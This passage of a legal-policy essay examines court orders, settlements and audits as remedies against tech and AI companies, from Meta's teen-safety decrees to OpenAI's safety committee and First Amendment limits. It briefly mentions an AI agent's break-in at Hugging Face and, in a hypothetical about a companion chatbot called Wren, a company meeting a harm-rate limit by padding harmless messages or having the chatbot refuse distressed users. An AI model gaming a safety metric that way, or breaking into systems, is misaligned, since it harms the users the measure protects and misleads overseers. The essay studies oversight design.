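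Secrecy about the results is harder to justify. The Google judgment forbids committee members to speak publicly about their work, and their reports go to the plaintiffs, Google and the court. That suits a dispute about search data, but if an auditor found that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, parents would need to know before the next quarterly report. A judge could order the company to publish within days the failure rate and the date of the repair, but to withhold the prompts that caused the failure so that nobody could copy them.

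## Do court-supervised changes to software work?

In August 2026 Meta came under two court orders about how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of Santa Fe wrote the first after a trial and refused New Mexico's request for an outside monitor. Twenty days later, a federal judge in Oakland entered a settlement that gives dozens of other states an independent auditor. Meta changes these apps constantly, as OpenAI changes ChatGPT, so the two orders are a good guide to what a state might get from an AI company by winning a trial or by settling.

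### The order a judge wrote

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. Florida later made both claims, among others, against OpenAI. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection statute 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers and had helped sexual predators reach children.

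The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, and to follow a long list of rules for five years. Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on the two apps combined. Meta must show them a screen linking to safety information at least once a week and stop sending them most notifications at night and during school hours. It must also "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized conversations between minors and its AI chatbots.

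Florida will probably pay most attention to the chatbot rule. Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet it claimed to be surprised that people misused its chatbots. Biedscheid found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected." That finding would weaken OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. But no developer can be sure that a language model will never produce a certain kind of reply. Meta has arguably broken the order if one conversation in 100,000 contains a prohibited reply, because Biedscheid set no tolerated failure rate and no test for measuring one.

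Biedscheid was more cautious elsewhere, and adopted many rules that Meta itself had proposed. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, noted that the state had wanted Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid left both features to lawmakers, partly because Meta's rivals also use them and he had no power over those companies. He also did not order strict age checks, and the New Mexico Department of Justice is now asking the legislature to require them (*State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026).

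New Mexico had proposed a five-year compliance monitor for Meta. Judge Biedscheid said at trial that he knew this was unprecedented and wanted to hear what was workable (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta presses state witnesses on scope of New Mexico's proposed monitorship*). A compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow down new safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*).

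Judge Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor for a different reason. Both sides had compared Meta to a polluting factory. He wrote that a factory's monitor measures known pollutants against set limits, but New Mexico's monitor would also have decided what to measure and what the limits should be. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year in public court filings. The state can have any agency or outside expert check those reports, and Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor or special master if the parties keep fighting over a particular requirement.

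Florida's request for "independent guardrails" has the same gap, but even a numerical standard can be ambiguous and hard to measure. Biedscheid ordered Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse images by at least 5 percent over five years, starting from a baseline that Meta reports. If the baseline is 60 percent, the target could be 63 percent or 65 percent, depending on whether "5 percent" means a relative increase or percentage points. Calculating the rate also requires an estimate of how many images Meta missed, which an outsider should make.

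Meta said it would appeal, The Jerusalem Post reported. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running until the appeals end, so it can't use up the term by appealing. An appeal can still delay the changes. In October 2026 a Washington State judge paused an injunction about political advertising while Meta asks the US Supreme Court to hear that case, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. A company that has agreed to an order rarely has grounds to appeal it.

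### The order Meta negotiated

The other states' case went to trial in Oakland that August, and Meta settled less than ten days later, Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reported. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas made its own deal. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had refused Elon Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI, entered the federal judgment on August 26, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Her decision was much easier than Biedscheid's. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) cites precedents that a court should approve a settlement if it is fair, reasonable and equitable and doesn't violate the law or public policy. She didn't have to decide how many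 hours on Instagram are too many, or whether the states had proved that they needed an auditor.

| | New Mexico's order | The 47 states' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
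| Romantic chatbot conversations with minors | Banned | No direct ban |
| Outside checker | None for now | Independent auditor for five years |
| Length | Five years | Ten years for most terms |
| Money | $375 million penalty and $567 million fund | Up to $17.1 billion |

The auditor may examine Meta's data, systems and records and question its staff, except about legally privileged matters, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reported that the attorneys general can also talk to the auditor directly. If the auditor finds a violation, the states must take it to court, because only the courts can enforce or modify the terms. Parents can't sue under the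 settlement, though they keep their other claims.

The auditor will serve for five years, but most of the obligations last ten. For the last five, the states will have to check compliance themselves or persuade a court to extend the audit. Like the audits that the Raines want from OpenAI, this one covers only the terms of the order, so it could miss a new feature that harms teenagers in a way the order doesn't address.

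Meta also negotiated over the problem that had held Biedscheid back, his inability to bind more than one company. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap settle their own cases and agree to product changes, Meta will cut its limit to one hour per app and lengthen the nightly block from six hours to nine, according to Platformer. Meta will pay the full $17.1 billion only if that happens, so the California Attorney General's Office expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion for the state. Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, which would also keep it from losing teenagers to them.

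Platformer objected that Congress, not a "social media cartel," should decide these matters. That is right in principle, but Congress hasn't acted. A state that settled with OpenAI could use a similar clause, requiring outside tests of each new model from the start and stricter tests once Google and Anthropic accept them too. That would partly answer OpenAI's complaint about being the only company that has to follow a rule.

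Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the settlement "real progress" in an interview with Gioino (2026) for *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. But he said it lacked his state's direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations and had weaker protection against adults who message children. Torrez had an interest in praising his own state's result, but the missing chatbot ban matters because the states gave up the rule that bore most directly on AI. They did get an auditor, which New Mexico couldn't get from a judge.

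EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out that many of the terms overlap with tools Meta says it already offers. The terms still have some value, because Meta could have withdrawn a voluntary tool at any time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) objected on more basic grounds, arguing that young people will lose access to speech and communities, that users of all ages will have to give up more personal information to prove their age, and that states may use the collected data for other law enforcement purposes. Florida's demand to keep minors off ChatGPT has the same drawback, because OpenAI can't exclude children without checking adults' ages too.

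Gonzalez Rogers has already seen how a company can obey an order about software without fulfilling its purpose. In 2021 she ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment systems outside its App Store. When the order took effect in 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting purchases and showed customers discouraging warnings. She held Apple in contempt in April 2025. An appeals court upheld that finding in December but rejected her complete ban on commissions. The case shows why an auditor with access to internal records is useful, since Apple's own documents helped persuade her that the company had set out to protect its revenue.

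### A pass mark for housing advertisements

Meta had already spent several years under a court order about an algorithm, with a numerical target and an outside reviewer. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused the company of discriminating in housing advertisements. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's algorithm then shows it to the eligible people it predicts are most likely to respond. The government said the algorithm relied partly on race and sex, which the Fair Housing Act forbids.

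The parties settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and had until December to build a fairer system. If the government didn't find the new system good enough, the settlement would end and the case would go to court. This sequence is useful for AI because the parties could wait to set the standard for the fix until someone had tried to build it.

In January 2023 they agreed on limits for how much the makeup of the audience that saw an advertisement could differ from that of the audience eligible to see it. For example, if women made up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 58 percent of the actual one, the difference was 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10 points or less for sex in 91.7 percent of the advertisements covered by the target, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81 percent.

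Meta's new system checks who is seeing an advertisement while it runs and adjusts its bids for advertising space to bring the audience's demographic mix closer to that of the users eligible to see it. The system estimates race statistically, partly from surnames and ZIP codes, because Meta doesn't ask users their race. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's figures every four months and confirmed that the company was meeting the targets. The court could settle disputes about what information Meta had to give Guidehouse.

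The order worked by the settlement's measure. To test whether it helped people find housing, Imana, Shen, Heidemann and a colleague (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran real advertisements. They found that the system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views rather than individuals, and it let Meta narrow a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favored group instead of more people in the other one.

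An AI order could fail in the same way. Suppose a decree limits Wren, the imaginary companion chatbot, to one harmful message in 5,000. The company could meet the limit by having Wren send more harmless messages, since doubling them would halve the rate without protecting anybody. Counting the users who receive a harmful message would be better, but the company could lower that number too by having Wren refuse to talk to anyone who seems unhappy.

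The housing order was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the settlement did not require the company to keep the system or pay for a reviewer after that date.

### Testing before use

The housing settlement let Meta keep running advertisements while it built the fix. A settlement with SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, comes closer to a pre-deployment requirement. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued after a landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She had a housing voucher, so a public agency would pay much of her rent, but her score did not account for it. She and the other plaintiffs argued that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters.

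In November 2024 a federal judge approved SafeRent's settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with housing vouchers unless an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and can still sell landlords the underlying background information.

This is one of the best precedents for the kind of order Florida wants, and private plaintiffs obtained it. An outsider tests the product before use, the company can't freely choose the tester, and a score that fails the test stays off the market. But SafeRent's product had one function, so validators can compare its scores with what tenants later did and check for differences between racial groups. Stopping scoring for some applicants also cost the company fairly little, whereas OpenAI would fight much harder before letting plaintiffs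 help choose who can block its next model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made companies stop using an algorithm or delete it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In December 2023 the agency announced a settlement with Rite Aid, whose drugstores had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said the errors were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

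The order barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. If the company later used any similar system, it would have to test the system for errors first and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores with about three years of the ban left, so nobody will learn how well those tests would have worked.

A change of government can undo such orders much faster. In 2024 the FTC voted three to two to ban Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from offering a service that wrote customer reviews, because people could use it to produce fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, saying that the original complaint hadn't met the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation.

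There was a reasonable argument against the Rytr order, since the FTC had blamed a general tool mostly for what its users might do with it. But the reversal also shows an advantage of court orders. The FTC could cancel the Rytr order itself because it was an agency order, but later commissioners would have had to ask a judge to lift the Rite Aid order, which a federal court had entered.

### Grok in Amsterdam and Dublin

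In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, and a fund for crime victims sued Grok's developer in Amsterdam. In March 2026 a judge in summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent cases, barred the company from generating or distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. The company would owe €100,000 for each day it disobeyed the order.

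The Amsterdam order needed no monitor because anyone with an account can test compliance by asking Grok for a forbidden picture. The developer said it had added safeguards, but the campaigners had managed to produce such material shortly before the hearing. A single success is strong evidence of a violation, while repeated refusals are much weaker evidence of compliance, because another wording might still work.

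A 2024 case in Ireland concerned training rather than output. X, the social network on which Grok runs, had used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In August the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop this. Within days X promised the court it would suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made the promise permanent, so the judge never had to rule on whether the training was lawful.

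That pause came quickly, but it was narrow. X stopped using one set of data but could keep offering Grok and training it on other material. The regulator's involvement also mattered. When a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne in May 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on public posts, the judges refused, and noted that the same Irish commission had not moved to stop Meta. European judges seem no more eager than American ones to halt AI training when a regulator has not acted to stop it.

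### OpenAI's committee with a stop button

In October 2025, without suing anyone, two American attorneys general obtained a power to halt AI releases. OpenAI wanted to reorganize its charity-controlled business into a more conventional company. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta not to object.

In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the company and that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

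On paper, the OpenAI committee's authority is stronger than anything a judge has ordered an AI developer to accept. It covers every model, it applies before release, and the committee doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. But the committee isn't an independent auditor, because its members are OpenAI directors who rely on information from the staff whose work they review. OpenAI credited its researchers, not the committee, for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have pushed for the delay in private, but the public can't tell how active it is.

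The commitment also covers only releases, so it would not have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face, and it might come too late for the self-improving models that eight states want to restrict.

Jennings and Bonta can't ask a judge to hold OpenAI in contempt if the committee does nothing, because no judge ordered these terms. They would have to sue and show that the company had broken its commitments. A state that settles with OpenAI now could put the same terms in a consent decree and add two requirements that the 2025 agreements lack. An outside tester would report to the committee before each release, and OpenAI would have to tell the state whenever managers overruled a recommendation to wait.

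### Changing or ending a decree

Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge change or end a decree if applying it in the future "is no longer equitable."

In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court explained when a court may change a consent decree. A 1979 decree had promised Boston's jail inmates single cells. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in a cell. The Court said the party seeking a change to a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and the new terms must be suited to that change. A party ordinarily can't rely on a change it expected when it signed the decree.

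So a company that had agreed to outside tests of each new model couldn't easily get out of them by arguing that it releases models more often than other firms. It would have a better case if Congress created a licensing system or if researchers showed that the test no longer measured anything useful. The rule also applies to the state. If it wanted to add tests for self-improvement in the third year of a decree, it would have to explain why it hadn't foreseen the issue, and that would be difficult after 2026.

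A better-drafted decree avoids the motion. It can let an expert committee update the tests, as the Google search judgment does. The parties can also agree to let the company strengthen protections but not weaken them. Biedscheid did something similar in New Mexico, where Meta may improve its safeguards for teenagers but can't reduce them during the five years without the state's written consent or a court order.

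Microsoft's technical committee stayed in place years longer than planned because the company's work was late. An AI decree could end after a set number of consecutive model releases pass the outside tests, instead of on a fixed date. The company would then have a reason to fix problems early, whereas a fixed date can make it better off arguing until the term runs out.

### Did anyone become safer?

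There is not yet good evidence that any of these orders reduced injuries. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), specialists said many of the settlement's terms may help but regulation may still be necessary. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) called the effect of Biedscheid's measures on young people's mental health unresolved. It's early, but the effects may remain unclear because the reports under these orders mostly cover compliance.

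A report that Meta cut off every teenager after two hours would show that the software enforces the time limit. To learn whether the limit helps teenagers, researchers would need to know how they were doing before the change and how similar teenagers did without it. The easiest method is to introduce a change to a random half of accounts a few months early and compare the two halves. Technology companies routinely test new features this way. Biedscheid didn't require it, though a court could easily write it into a decree.

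Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, which is enough to measure some effects of a new rule. Suppose 10 percent of them get an unwanted sexual message in a given month, and the rule cuts that to 9 percent. A study would need about 13,500 teenagers with the rule and 13,500 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An effect on suicide would be much harder to detect. If 40 of those users died by suicide in a typical year, a 10 percent reduction would mean four fewer deaths, and chance alone often moves a count that size up or down by six.

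Someone also has to measure whether teenagers switch to other products. If they spend an hour less on Instagram and an hour more on TikTok, the change will look like a success in Meta's figures. The same could happen if a court makes a chatbot safer but less engaging, so a study should track teenagers across products rather than accounts on one product. Schools or health departments could do this through surveys, with parents' consent.

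Researchers can't do much of this work if the company chooses who sees its data. A less noticed part of Biedscheid's order requires Meta to keep its research library open and has university oversight boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers and projects qualify. An AI company could give similar access to samples of real conversations with the names removed. Outsiders could then count how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm before and after a court-ordered change, using the same definition both times.

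## Speech, preemption and territorial limits on an order

Suppose Florida proves that ChatGPT is dangerous and gives the judge a workable test and a monitor. OpenAI could still argue that the order violates the First Amendment, that federal law displaces it, that the judge should leave the matter to an agency, or that Florida has no authority over computers in other states. Most of these arguments are stronger against a pause than against an audit.

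### A newspaper closed as a nuisance

Florida and the nonprofits both allege a public nuisance, as the state did in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the leading case on prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In the 1920s a Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance, and one judge used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Under its ruling, a judge couldn't stop the paper's next issue, though anyone the paper libeled could sue for damages afterward.

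If a chatbot's answers count as speech, an order to release no new model until an outside tester approves it closely resembles a censor's licensing requirement. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film licensing system must work quickly and that the censor must go to court to justify any refusal. Florida's proposal would put that burden on OpenAI instead. To satisfy *Freedman*, the order might have to give the tester a short deadline and make the state defend each refusal before the judge.

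The rule has exceptions. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. The case is the closest precedent for a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe. But the judge was applying a federal secrecy statute to a specific article he could read, while the nonprofits want to stop models that don't exist yet.

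### Are a chatbot's words speech?

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando issued the best-known ruling on this question in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company also argued that the court order she sought would violate that right by fundamentally altering the chatbots.

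Conway let the company invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She relied on a concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had made a similar argument to Conway, that a language model produces text by statistical methods and without human intent.

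The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong. In Goldman (2025), *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is. Goldman has the better argument, because developers choose the training data and shape how a model answers, and users read the answers for the same reasons they read anything else.

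A chatbot's reply can still be unlawful even if its output counts as speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, pointed out that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The First Amendment also doesn't protect misleading advertising, so Florida could still get an order against false safety claims.

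*Garcia* will not resolve the question, because Conway refused to let the company appeal early (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*) and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false accusations by a Google chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Her approach fits Goldman's view, since only a statement can defame anyone. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

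Conway offered judges a way around the problem by treating the Character.AI app as a product where the mother complained of its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than of the ideas in its replies. Goldman replied that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says, and that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks. A month later the Supreme Court weakened the second point by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on sites with a large share of sexual material. But most of what ChatGPT writes isn't sexual, and in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Florida's demand to keep minors off ChatGPT entirely is therefore vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A narrower order about sexual or self-harm conversations would be easier to defend.

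### Code that does things

Companies can also argue that a model is itself speech because it is software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export license. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was expression because programmers read code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Its reasoning also relied on people reading the code, and nobody reads a model's billions of weights for their ideas.

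*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) helps plaintiffs more. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an injunction against posting it, because the injunction targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

That reasoning fits an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) fits too. In that case, New York wanted to close a bookstore as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the store from closure, since the state was acting against the prostitution, not the books. An order based on the July break-in at Hugging Face would therefore be easier to defend than one based on what ChatGPT told teenagers. Under *Corley*, however, the order can't burden much more speech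 than necessary. A judge could require sealed test environments, but would struggle to justify a ban on all more capable models.

### What an audit can make a company publish

An audit raises a different speech problem, because the state can't freely compel a company to speak. In the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and several other categories of content. A platform that left out required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

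The judges found that the reports would reveal a company's opinions on bitterly disputed subjects, although California called the law a transparency measure. They applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and told the trial court to block the parts of the law that required those reports. They distinguished product warnings, which face an easier test if they are factual and uncontroversial, and left open whether a state may require more general reports on how a platform enforces its rules.

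An audit order can avoid most of the trouble:

| What the order requires | Free-speech risk |
|---|---|
| Let an auditor test the model and report to the judge | Low, because the company expresses no opinion |
| Publish how often the model encouraged self-harm in the tests | Fairly low, if the order defines the failure precisely |
| Explain publicly why the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable | High, because experts and politicians dispute the answer |

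The catastrophic-risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires are close to what the last row of the table describes. A judge who wants that information could have the auditor write the assessment instead of the developer.

### Who wrote the reply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim generally can't sue Meta as the publisher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a chatbot's reply is harder to classify because the user didn't write it, the developer didn't choose its exact words, and the model isn't a legal person.

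Two rulings from March 2026 suggest that courts may treat advertising text written by a platform's AI differently from advertisements the platform only promotes. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money after seeing fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. Judge Richard Seeborg of San Francisco refused to apply Section 230 because the language was "still the creation of Meta." In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithm had promoted advertisements written by scammers, and Seeborg dismissed the case. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads *Bouck* as leaving new AI text unprotected, though text that a model copies word for word from elsewhere may still be covered.

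Other decisions are mixed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes one that let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But even *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from Munger, Tolles & Olson, which has defended Character Technologies, describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply the law early in AI cases. Section 230 is therefore a weak defense against an audit or pause based on what a model itself wrote or did.

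Beating it can create a new problem. In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* after all, reasoning that if Meta's own words had misled investors, this was really a securities case, and a federal statute bars many such suits under state law. Florida faces a milder version of this problem. The more firmly it argues that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own words, the more easily OpenAI can claim them as protected speech.

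### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Federal law can displace state law if Congress says so or if a company can't obey both. A president can't displace state law just by instructing federal agencies, which is mostly what President Trump did on December 11, 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and threatened the broadband grants of states that have them. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard and the FTC to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

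Either agency could displace state law only if Congress had given it the power, and a judge would decide independently whether Congress had. The order also told officials to draft a bill for Congress, but the bill was not to override otherwise lawful state child-safety protections, and much of Florida's case is about children.

The campaign continued through 2026 without producing a statute. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that in June the White House and Congress discussed limiting state AI laws in exchange for support on child online safety. In July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a federal proposal singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice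 Department backed xAI, Grok's developer, in its suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that digitally undress people. The department could file a similar statement for OpenAI, and a judge would have to consider it but wouldn't have to agree.

States passed more AI rules anyway, and in September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). As of December 2026, no federal statute generally displaces state tort or consumer-protection law for AI models. Narrower statutes still matter, including Section 230, the securities law that defeated the suit in *Bouck*, and the federal children's privacy law, which overrides inconsistent state rules.

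A new Congress could change this quickly. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Florida could argue that its consumer statute doesn't target AI development because it covers every trade. OpenAI would respond that a court order to stop training does target development. An order to test a chatbot already on sale would be more likely to survive because it concerns the product's use.

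Stronger federal regulation could also block plaintiffs' state-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court threw out his state-law claims because the FDA had approved the device before sale, and the device statute forbids states to add different requirements. A year later, the Court let a patient injured by a drug sue under state law because Congress had put no such clause in the drug statute. If a federal regulator starts approving AI models, AI companies will want a clause like the one in the device statute. The split over car recalls shows that the wording of a single clause can matter a great deal.

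### Waiting for an agency that doesn't exist

A Texas judge relied on primary jurisdiction to leave the "park it now" alert to NHTSA, but OpenAI would have trouble identifying a comparable agency for its products. The FTC has been investigating chatbots' effects on children since 2025, as Rinkerman notes, but it has no power to approve a model. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June have little bearing on a case about a teenager in Florida. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of Congress introduced a bill in July to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm," which suggests that they didn't think the department already had that power.

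California's version of the argument is more dangerous to the nonprofits, because part of it doesn't depend on an agency. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a class action under the Unfair Competition Law accused nursing homes of providing less than the state-required 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day. The appeals court agreed that the trial judge should decline to decide the case. A judge would have had to determine which homes and employees the rule covered, then supervise staffing at all those homes, although the state health department already had that job.

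The court explained that a judge may refuse an injunction that would:

- make the court do an agency's work;
- require it to settle complex economic policy;
- be unnecessarily burdensome to supervise when better remedies exist.

The nonprofits can answer the first point by saying that no agency does this work. Later California decisions also help them, because they treat abstention as generally proper only when the plaintiff has another way to get the issue resolved. But the companies will say that capping the capability of five firms' models is economic policy of the most complex kind, and that the nonprofits can take the issue to the legislature. A judge might well agree. An audit of one chatbot against its maker's own safety claims looks much more like ordinary fraud litigation. *Alvarado* doesn't apply to damages, so a judge who refused a pause would still have to hear an injured user's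 claim for damages.

Companies sometimes ask one court to wait for another. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT, because related state cases wouldn't resolve every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### A training run in another state

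OpenAI could train its next model in Texas, run it from several states and sell it around the world. A court that has power over a company can order it to act, or stop acting, outside the state, because the order binds the company itself. Florida's courts have that power over OpenAI for claims connected with its business there. California's courts have broader power over the four companies in the nonprofits' suit that are headquartered in California.

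The harder question is how far a state's law may reach. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury punished BMW for selling repainted cars as new across the country. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but couldn't penalize BMW for sales that were lawful in other states and affected nobody in Alabama. OpenAI would use the case against a Florida order to stop training in Texas. Florida would reply, correctly, that the finished model will affect Floridians, but the same reasoning would cover almost everything OpenAI does.

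States have more freedom to set conditions on what people sell inside their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. Nearly all the farms were in other states. The Constitution's commerce clause limits state laws that burden trade between states, but the Court rejected the farmers' claim that a law is invalid just because it changes how people work in other states. By that reasoning, Florida could require an outside test of any model OpenAI offers to Floridians.

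Such an order would often have national effects, because the company would probably test the model once and sell the same version everywhere. But OpenAI could instead withdraw from Florida, which has about 7 percent of the US population, and keep releasing untested models in the rest of the country. A judge can't limit a pause in training to Florida, because no part of a training run is specific to the state.

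A California judge has a better claim over training, since many of the people who plan and direct it work in the state. But the nonprofits would still face *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), in which the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to unpaid overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states. Oracle had its headquarters in California and had made its pay decisions there, but the court looked to where the unlawful act took place. The AI companies will argue that training happens at the data center, and the nonprofits will fairly reply that it happens wherever engineers start and direct the run.

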